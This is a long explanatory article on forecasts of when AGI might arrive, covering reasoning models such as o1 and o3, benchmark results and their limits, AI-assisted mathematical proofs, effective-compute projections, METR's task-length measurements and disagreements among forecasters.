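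None of the three benchmarks involved changing the weights, so they don't show whether that would work better. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small component to the network that keeps learning from experience. This would leave most of the original weights unchanged and might limit the forgetting.

Demis Hassabis, who heads the company that made Gemini 1.5, evidently doesn't think a long context window has solved the problem of memory. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in an April 2026 interview he named continual learning and memory among the problems researchers still had to solve before AGI. He has since brought his date for AGI forward, so he can't expect these problems to take very long to solve.

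## What did models trained to reason step by step add to the case?

Better memory doesn't help a system much if it can't work through a hard problem in a single session. Language models were poor at this until September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long private chain of thought before it answers. In December, OpenAI showed test results for a successor, o3. Some people online took o3 as a sign that AGI was close, though few explained why.

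### Learning from answers that a computer can check

According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, models such as the original GPT-4 reasoned better when good prompts asked them to think aloud, but the benefit shrank quickly as the chains of reasoning got longer.

o1 learned to use longer chains through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives only an outline of the method. The training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck. OpenAI didn't explain how it scored the attempts. Outsiders generally assumed that it relied on problems with answers a computer can check.

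A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. In one attempt, it might subtract the 333 multiples of 3 and the 199 multiples of 5, and answer 467. In another, it might check whether it has subtracted any numbers twice, find the 66 multiples of 15, add them back and answer 533. A program compares both answers with the correct one. Training then makes the second chain of reasoning more likely, including the check for double subtraction, although nobody told the model that this check was useful.

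In its simplest form, the adjustment after each attempt is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c,a\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $c$ the chain of thought, $a$ the answer, and $\pi_\theta(c,a\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that chain and answer. The score $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the average score of the attempts at that problem, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. A right answer makes $r-b$ positive, so the chain that led to it becomes more likely. OpenAI's version is probably more elaborate.

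If every attempt at a problem fails, $r$ and $b$ are both zero and the model learns nothing, so it must solve the problem occasionally before it can improve. These successes can be very rare. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. In a 2025 debate about the method, one commenter argued that a series of gradually harder problems could therefore take a model much further than its first attempts suggest.

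The other change was that o1 spends more computation on each question. OpenAI's charts show its accuracy on a mathematics exam rising steadily each time computation was multiplied by the same factor, whether in reinforcement learning or in answering questions.

### What o1 and o3 could do, and at what cost

The exam was the 2024 AIME, which has 15 problems for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's figures make it possible to compare single attempts with the most common answer among 64:

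| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o did far worse with 64 attempts than o1 did with one, so running the older model more times did not make up for its lack of o1's training. o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for these tests, and at first the public could use only the weaker o1-preview.

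o1 also beat experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't make it more capable than such a person in every respect. The improvement over GPT-4o was uneven. On single attempts it was 33 points in physics, about 25 in chemistry and less than eight in biology, although GPT-4o had started at about 60% in both physics and biology. The training may have helped most with questions that require long calculations.

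A version of o1 with extra training in programming attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the usual 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It could evidently write gold-medal solutions, but it needed the contest's grader to identify them among its many attempts.

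o3's results on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles were a bigger surprise. Models in the GPT series had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports, o3 scored 75.7% on a partly secret set of 100 puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. Each attempt averaged about 55,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra computation bought more attempts and not longer thought.

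OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. A large combination of programs from ARC Prize's own competition, each using little computing power, could also score 81% on a private set of puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, put the cost of 400 public puzzles at o3's cheaper setting at $6,677, or about $17 each. ARC Prize's estimate for the expensive setting rose from around $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize now estimates $4,560 per puzzle, based on the price of the later o3-pro. That is still about 900 times what it paid a person.

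The third result came from FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch built from problems by more than 60 mathematicians. o3 solved 25.2%, far more than any earlier model. The public also learned on the day o3 was announced that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI owned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

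Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the released o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it. OpenAI's 25% figure may still have been accurate, since the released model was different and OpenAI's tests allowed much more reasoning time than ordinary users got.

o1 and o3 were announced when many people were saying that scaling had stalled, meaning that larger models trained on more text were no longer improving much. The new models seemed to counter this claim because they gave developers another way to turn computation into ability. But ARC Prize took o3 as evidence that scaling up the old method was not enough. It argued that no amount of extra computation would have got o3's scores out of GPT-4, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. The results therefore supported short timelines only if the new training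 worked on much more than puzzles and exams.

### The dispute over problems that are hard to check

Vladimir Nesov, despite his short timeline, was unsure that training models to reason would make them generally capable. He thought o3 showed that reinforcement learning makes language models stronger, and doesn't merely bring out abilities they already had. But it works directly only on problems with verifiable solutions, and a generally useful AI also has to handle tasks that nobody can even state precisely. Predicting text teaches a bit of everything because it is such a general task, but nobody knew how to produce suitable reinforcement learning problems for tasks without verifiable solutions, or how far skill at the verifiable ones would carry over. He thought larger models might generalise further, but that only experiments could settle the question.

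Thane Ruthenis was more definite in *A Bear Case* (2025), predicting that the training would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He expected models to become reliable tools for certain fixed tasks but fail outside them. He pictured their abilities as scattered points, each a problem with a solution in the training data, plus a small area around each. A model that can do one task might fail at a very similar one that a person could usually do.

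He also argued that a model that had really learned to reason should be able to continue productively for as long as a problem needed. Instead, each new model seemed to manage a somewhat longer stretch of reasoning than the last, at a much higher training cost. By this account, o3 had memorised more patterns than o1 but would still go wrong on a complicated enough problem.

Even within mathematics, success on problems with checkable answers could be a poor guide to how well a model reasons. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), an essay by a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, makes this point about o3-mini, a smaller model. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with its reasoning set to high and access to Python. Yet the essayist couldn't get it to solve any recent Olympiad problem, and on a Hungarian school competition it did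 worse than he had in ninth grade. One problem asked whether a grasshopper could visit every positive integer exactly once while also using every jump length exactly once. Five pupils in eighth and ninth grade had solved it, but o3-mini kept getting even the yes-or-no answer wrong.

He attributed this to FrontierMath's format, which accepts only answers a computer can mark, such as an integer or a matrix. He had helped select competition problems and knew that creative ones are surprisingly hard to write in that format. Mathematicians mostly need proofs, and in early 2025 the models were still bad at those. His own tests used the ordinary chat version with only a few tries per problem, so they probably understated what the model could do.

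Ruthenis's critics made two main replies. The first was that developers could make far more tasks checkable. Planning against an opponent, for example, can be tested in a competitive game, where a program only has to check who won. The second was that the method might not need to extend far beyond programming and mathematics. Much of AI research consists of these two activities, so a system that excelled at both could help researchers find whatever was still missing.

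### What happened to the puzzles and the mathematics

ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles, came out in March 2025. People could solve its puzzles in two attempts or fewer without training, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0% and o1-pro an estimated 1%, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% fourteen months later.

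This improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that models know only problems in or near their training data, unless developers had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. They may well have done so, as OpenAI did with the original set. The puzzles also have exact answers, so the improvement shows how well the training works on checkable problems but is little evidence about other problems. The same model still did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, only partly because of the harness.

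Models also beat FrontierMath. Epoch AI added a fourth tier of exceptionally difficult problems, with 43 in the corrected set, and declared that tier saturated in September 2026. Ruthenis had mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 because he didn't consider it very difficult, so this result isn't evidence against him.

He expected that longer chains of thought would not lead to mathematics "being solved", and wrote that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced a series of proofs of famous open problems. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

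| Claim | Announced | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down (OpenAI) | 8 September | Outside researchers found that the Lean code and the paper don't match, but their leader thinks the code does solve the problem |
| The local smoothing conjecture about waves, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof and Lean code published for independent review |
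| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can be, is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof published, with three computer scientists to lead the review |
| Yang–Mills theory in physics is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November, but the prose proof is unpublished |
| A fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force (Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI) | 20 November | No outside check reported, and part of the supporting computation is unpublished |
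| The Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Lean specialists certified the statement and the proof on 21 November |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the first proof to an internal AI system. Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the September result massive but controversial. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) covers the dispute about its paper. Dir.bg's Bulgarian-language article *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) describes the plans for reviewing the October results on waves and algorithms.

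The Riemann proof has the best support. Its Lean version runs to 17 million lines, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says it could be wrong only if several separate checking programs all had unnoticed bugs. A checker confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must also check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the specialists did so. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not decided by December whether to pay it. The November fluid proof is much less certain, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

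These proofs are strong evidence that models can do more than reuse solutions from their training data. Claude had no complete published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people valued the problem partly because they expected a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

The Yang–Mills result fits Ruthenis's picture somewhat better. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He saw no similar starting point for the other half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", and guessed that a solution was still far off.

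AI has progressed much further in mathematics than Ruthenis expected, though it hasn't completely solved it. In early 2025, models did well on numerical answers and badly on proofs. Nesov's version of the worry still applies, because Lean lets a computer check proofs too, so the skill that o3-mini lacked is now part of checkable mathematics. The newest systems may also differ from o1 in many other ways, so we can't attribute all of the progress to reasoning training.

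### Work without an answer key

The proofs did involve some work that Lean can't check. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the Lean code seems to be sound, but the paper meant to explain it describes something different. OpenAI suggests that its models found two distinct proofs. Either way, the error was in matching an explanation to the code, which no automatic check covered.

Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he wrote in a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. No program can determine in advance which approach deserves a mathematician's effort. Claude might have chosen equally well if he had left the decision to it, but we can't tell from the proof.

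When OpenAI launched o1, it had people compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests, without telling them which model had written which. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* (2024). So the benefits of training the model to reason step by step did not extend to at least one kind of work without a right answer. o1-preview was an early model, though, and its successors may be better writers.

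Preference votes are also a weak test of reasoning. Ruthenis argued that a model can seem smarter just because its makers have given it a more appealing personality. He added that people who brainstorm with a model often do the hard part themselves, by picking out its good ideas and ignoring the rest. If he is right, impressive conversations about philosophy or business strategy are weak evidence of how well a model would do alone. Bad impressions are unreliable too, since someone who finds a model's advice useless may simply dislike its style.

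Understanding AI leaves open the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner has to guess what a couple will enjoy, keep two families on speaking terms and decide when a cheaper caterer is worth the risk. She learns how well she did only months later, and even then she can't tell whether another plan would have been better. Many ordinary jobs resemble wedding planning more than they resemble proving a theorem.

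Such jobs might matter less for timelines if the critics are right that programming and mathematics are enough to speed up AI research. But Ruthenis doubted that research is easy to check either. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid or that a program runs faster. Researchers also have to judge whether a new idea is worth a year of work before there is anything to test, and a computer can't easily check that judgment.

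## How did forecasters turn recent progress into a date?

To turn better scores on puzzles and proofs into a date, a forecaster has to choose something to measure, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide how much of it would amount to human-level reasoning. The last step is usually the hardest to defend.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He published his much-discussed calculation in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

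He counted effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts the same as a computer ten times as powerful. The computation used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) each year, and algorithms had been improving at about the same rate. Over four years this gives

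$$(0.5 + 0.5) \times 4 = 4 \text{ orders of magnitude}, \qquad 10^4 = 10{,}000.$$

Aschenbrenner's best guess was that by the end of 2027, AI models would have about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, an increase of five orders of magnitude, with a range of three to six. He expected about two of these to come from better algorithms. He thought hardware would very likely add another two, and could plausibly add three if someone built a computing cluster for more than $100 billion. His best guess therefore appears to assume that someone would build that cluster.

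That extra factor of ten matters because he expected the next jump to match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and four orders would fall short of even the lower figure. At one order of magnitude a year from the end of 2023, a jump that size would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2029.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in 2025 and revised in October 2026, uses similar rates. Training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. That would allow a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by around 2028. However, the growth of pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) has slowed somewhat because companies found better uses for the computation.

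### "Unhobbling"

The sum covers only the training of the base model. Aschenbrenner added a separate category, "unhobbling", for removing limits on how well a model can use what it has learned, through methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, tools, scaffolding and longer context windows. He cited METR's tests of GPT-4 on agent tasks, in which the success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding.

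Aschenbrenner didn't add unhobbling to the total because he had no common scale for it, but he tried a rough conversion for one part. GPT-4 could reason usefully for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like several months of thought, and would take four orders of magnitude more computation when the model is used. In the board game Hex, using 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play had made up for using one order of magnitude less in training. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more computation in use would be equivalent to 3.3 more in training, which he rounded to three.

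*Situational Awareness* suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to think for longer. OpenAI announced o1 three months later, so the essay was right about the direction. How much training compute longer thinking can replace is much less certain, because the estimate comes from a game in which a computer can always tell who won.

### From computation to an expert

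To estimate from effective compute when AI could do the work of an AI researcher, Aschenbrenner compared each model with a person at some stage of education.

| Model | Training computation | His comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | About 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | Preschooler |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Elementary-school pupil |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Smart high-school student |
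| Leading model at the end of 2027 | 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's | Expert, or someone with a doctorate |

The first two columns are based on public estimates. The last is his own judgment, and the forecast depends on it. More computation lowers a model's prediction error quite reliably, but no known law connects a given level of error to a school grade. Even if the first three comparisons are fair, the next step might need far more computation than the last one did. It might also need something different, because a good AI researcher has skills that school exams don't test.

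Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that even the comparison of GPT-4 to a high-school student was wrong. High-school students can learn to drive and can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief, while GPT-4 got less than 10% of its arithmetic right once the numbers had five digits. A person with GPT-4's exam results could have done many jobs that it couldn't, so the results overstated its general ability. He also thought unhobbling assumed the ability it was supposed to provide, since access to the internet doesn't help much if a model can't judge which information to use.

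His other main objection concerned data. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that companies were running out of internet text and that there was "a very real chance things stall out". He expected researchers to find a way around the problem, partly because they had overcome so many earlier obstacles. In 2021, for example, the best models solved about 5% of a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A year later they solved 50%, well above what professional forecasters had predicted. Kannegieter replied that Aschenbrenner was relying on faith in researchers and had not offered a solution.

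Researchers did find a partial solution, which 80,000 Hours explains is to train the next model on a reasoning model's correct solutions. Kannegieter's examples from arithmetic and the ARC grid puzzles are also badly out of date. But he had asked how anyone would know whether artificial data matched the real world, and checking answers settles that only for problems with checkable answers. His conclusion was fairly moderate. He thought that even with a ten-year delay, AGI would arrive well before surveyed researchers expected.

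### Benchmarks and gaps

Around the start of 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster with the AI Futures Project, outlined an argument that starts with tests resembling AI research rather than a scale from preschooler to expert. He asked what would still be missing once models had mastered those tests.

His target was AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would if nobody had built new AI after 2024. He thought this would require AI that could do nearly all research engineering (setting up and monitoring experiments) and choose which experiments to run at least as well as the typical researcher at a leading company.

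The most relevant test was RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. From past trends, Lifland saw roughly an even chance that models would saturate it (score about as high as it allows) by the end of 2025. He then listed the main gaps between that point and his target:

- Real projects take people much longer than the tasks in the benchmark.
- Researchers often get slow or unclear feedback on whether an idea is working.
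- They work with large existing bodies of code.
- AI would have to become much cheaper or faster than human researchers.

Lifland also allowed for gaps he hadn't thought of. He then estimated how long it would take to cross all the gaps at the pace of 2024, and adjusted for growth in computing power and for the help AI would give researchers along the way. He found it plausible that AI would reach his target by the end of 2028. AGI by a more demanding definition could follow within about a year.

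An invented example shows how much the adjustment can matter. Suppose models saturate the benchmark at the end of 2025, and crossing the gaps would take $G$ years at the 2024 pace. If research then speeds up steadily, so that after $u$ years it runs at $1+u$ times the 2024 pace, models have crossed the gaps when

$$u + \frac{u^2}{2} = G.$$

If $G$ is five years, they get there after 2.3 years, in spring 2028. If $G$ is ten, they get there in summer 2029. Without a speed-up, the dates would be the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. So if a forecaster expects research to accelerate, even a large error in estimating the gaps can shift the forecast date by only a year or so.

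Lifland considered the time needed to cross the gaps the most important and least certain part of the argument. There was little data on this, and he accepted that someone could expect the crossings to take a long time without contradicting the data.

One critic thought this problem was built into the method. Companies improve what they can measure, which by definition includes benchmarks. The gaps are whatever benchmarks leave out, so progress on them should be slower, and any forecast based on recent benchmark scores will be too optimistic. The critic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, better than himself at formal programming contests but unable to do his job for even an hour. He found it hard to say precisely what was missing, and noted that if he could, somebody would already have made a benchmark for it.

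Another critic pointed out that RE-Bench tasks don't involve inventing new approaches to AI. If AGI requires one, automating the engineering might speed up only the less important kind of research. Lifland answered that cheap experiments would probably help people find new approaches sooner, but he agreed that his method would be weaker if nearly all progress came from them.

### How METR measured the length of tasks

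In March 2025 METR published a measurement of the first gap on Lifland's list. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on RE-Bench, a broader collection called HCAST and 66 shorter tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

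$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $k$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For o3 it was about 110 minutes.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a $k$ of about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be only about two minutes. This is an extrapolation, and the real figure could be quite different, but it gives some support to an objection by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. He argues in *Misplaced panic over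 AI progress* that 50% is a very low standard when the main problem with these systems is reliability.

Forecasters care most about how fast the time horizon grows. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates a less sharp change, with doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. By October 2026, the organization 80,000 Hours was using four months for the whole period since 2024.

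If the horizon is $h_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches length $H$ after $D \log_2(H/h_0)$ months. With an 80% horizon of three hours in September 2026, the figure 80,000 Hours uses, the dates are:

| Length of task at 80% success | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | August 2028 | Early 2030 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2029 | Early 2032 |

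The forecaster still has to decide which row counts as human-level. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model with a one-month horizon might be about as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. It expects that a model that can do year-long programming tasks could probably also do messier work that takes days or weeks, and would be close to AGI. These are judgments about how skill at METR's tasks carries over to other work, and forecasters can't derive them from the curve.

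The current tasks also can't measure the best models well. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that it usually fails, and the original set included nothing longer than 16 hours. Once a model solves many of the longest tasks, the data provide very little evidence of where its limit is. This explains METR's warning about values above 16 hours. The problem was visible even below that level. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart.

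Longer tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the tests more like ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says the people METR timed were too few and too similar to METR's own staff. He also quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. AI performance starts from a lower level on the messier tasks in METR's set, but METR found similar rates of progress on those tasks and in other fields, according to 80,000 Hours.

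METR has since tried to measure the cost gap too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes tests in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spent about $2,500 on each further 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Depending on the model, AI was the better buy up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, so it could already save money on small improvements but not on large ones.

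### Naam's evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its models completed research tasks for its own staff. The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam used them in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that, from January to July, the models could complete tasks that take a person about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. July's results were similar to those for the whole period, although OpenAI had been releasing better models.

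Naam returned to the subject in November, after OpenAI had added more months to its chart and Google had released a similar one for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, having raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Projecting METR's results with Epoch's general index of AI ability gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

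Part of this gap exists because METR times its tasks on generally skilled programmers, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code and may do the same job much faster. Naam mentions an estimate that this familiarity makes as much as a tenfold difference. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times.

If horizons at work doubled as fast as METR's, even a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. Naam accepts this arithmetic, but his more important claim is that horizons at work are growing much more slowly. He finds that those at OpenAI grew far less from June to October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario implied. If that continues, the dates in the table above are much too early for real research.

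A few months of data from one company can't settle the question. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give their models, and they may choose harder tasks of the same length as the models improve. The success rate could then stay flat even though the models were getting better. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but its tasks are cleaner than the ones people need done.

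Some evidence from November points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take a lot on trust.

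Several commentators with short timelines gave the report great weight. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi took it as confirmation that AI was already speeding up its own development. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cited it in explaining why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Naam, who had also read the report, noted that some of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano had traced much of it to higher spending and other inputs.

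The two sets of results could both be right if AI is improving quickly at what companies can test and slowly at the rest, which is what Lifland's critic expected. METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, while Naam's figures come from everyday work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

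### Why the chances might be highest before about 2030

The third way of getting a date relies on the idea that spending can't keep growing so quickly, and it doesn't require anyone to know exactly what AGI needs. Vladimir Nesov's forecast relies on the same idea, and Aschenbrenner added a version of the argument to his chapter. He had once thought it unreasonable to single out the current decade, but changed his mind when he spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. He expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and much more slowly from the early 2030s.

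If $x(t)$ is the number of orders of magnitude added by time $t$, and $q(x)$ is how likely each further order is to be the one that produces AGI, the probability per year is

$$p(t) = q(x(t)) \cdot \frac{dx}{dt}.$$

When growth slows, $dx/dt$ falls, and each year carries less probability even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind about what AGI requires.

80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect a slowdown. The computing power available for AI is growing about threefold a year, partly because AI has been taking over factory capacity that used to make mobile phone chips. AI chips already use around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once they use all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. From 2029, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year. With chips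 becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year.

Electricity is another constraint. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many chips would need 40%. The supply of talented researchers would also run out if every company kept growing like OpenAI, which went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 believes AGI will need between zero and five more orders of magnitude of computing power, and thinks every number in that range is equally likely. If computing power triples each year until the end of 2030, she should give AGI a 38% chance of arriving by then, or about 9.5% a year. If growth then slows to 50% a year, her annual probability drops to 3.5% and her median date is in 2034. If computing power had kept tripling, her median would have been early 2032.

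The slowdown makes the next few years the most likely time for AGI to arrive, but it also moves the median later. The chance of AGI before 2030 depends on how many orders of magnitude might be needed. She got 38% by assuming that five would certainly be enough. If as many as 20 might be needed, the chance would be less than 10%, although the next few years would still be the most likely time. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about the median for this reason, and claimed only that the single most likely year should fall in this decade or soon after.

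These limits may loosen. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC spent only $150 billion on new capacity and equipment over five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for much more. AI might also do enough research to make up for the shortage of people. 80,000 Hours expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032, when either AI helps overcome these limits or progress slows. Leaving aside a deliberate pause, it gives a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to a slower route that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. Its author says these figures can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

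## Why did other forecasters, with the same evidence, expect a much longer wait?

Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil spent three hours in November 2023 comparing their reasons in writing. They all knew what GPT-4 could do and expected more computing power to keep making AI better. Yet their median waits for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

Near the end they tried an exercise, which Cotra and colleagues record. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario of rapid progress from 2024 onwards, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Each of them then estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would be if the scenario had come true up to each stage.

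| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| It becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and it roughly doubles the productivity of AI companies' researchers and engineers | 90% | 75% | 30% |
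| AI does nearly all the research at the company that built it | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's figures climb fairly evenly because she found the whole scenario plausible and mainly doubted its speed. Erdil's figures stay low while AI becomes a successful product, then jump when it takes over research. He took that last stage to mean AI doing basically all the work of running a lab, and said his figure would be far below 95% if AI did only the machine-learning research. So most of Kokotajlo's scenario could have come true and Erdil would still have expected a long wait.

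### Learning something new from a few examples

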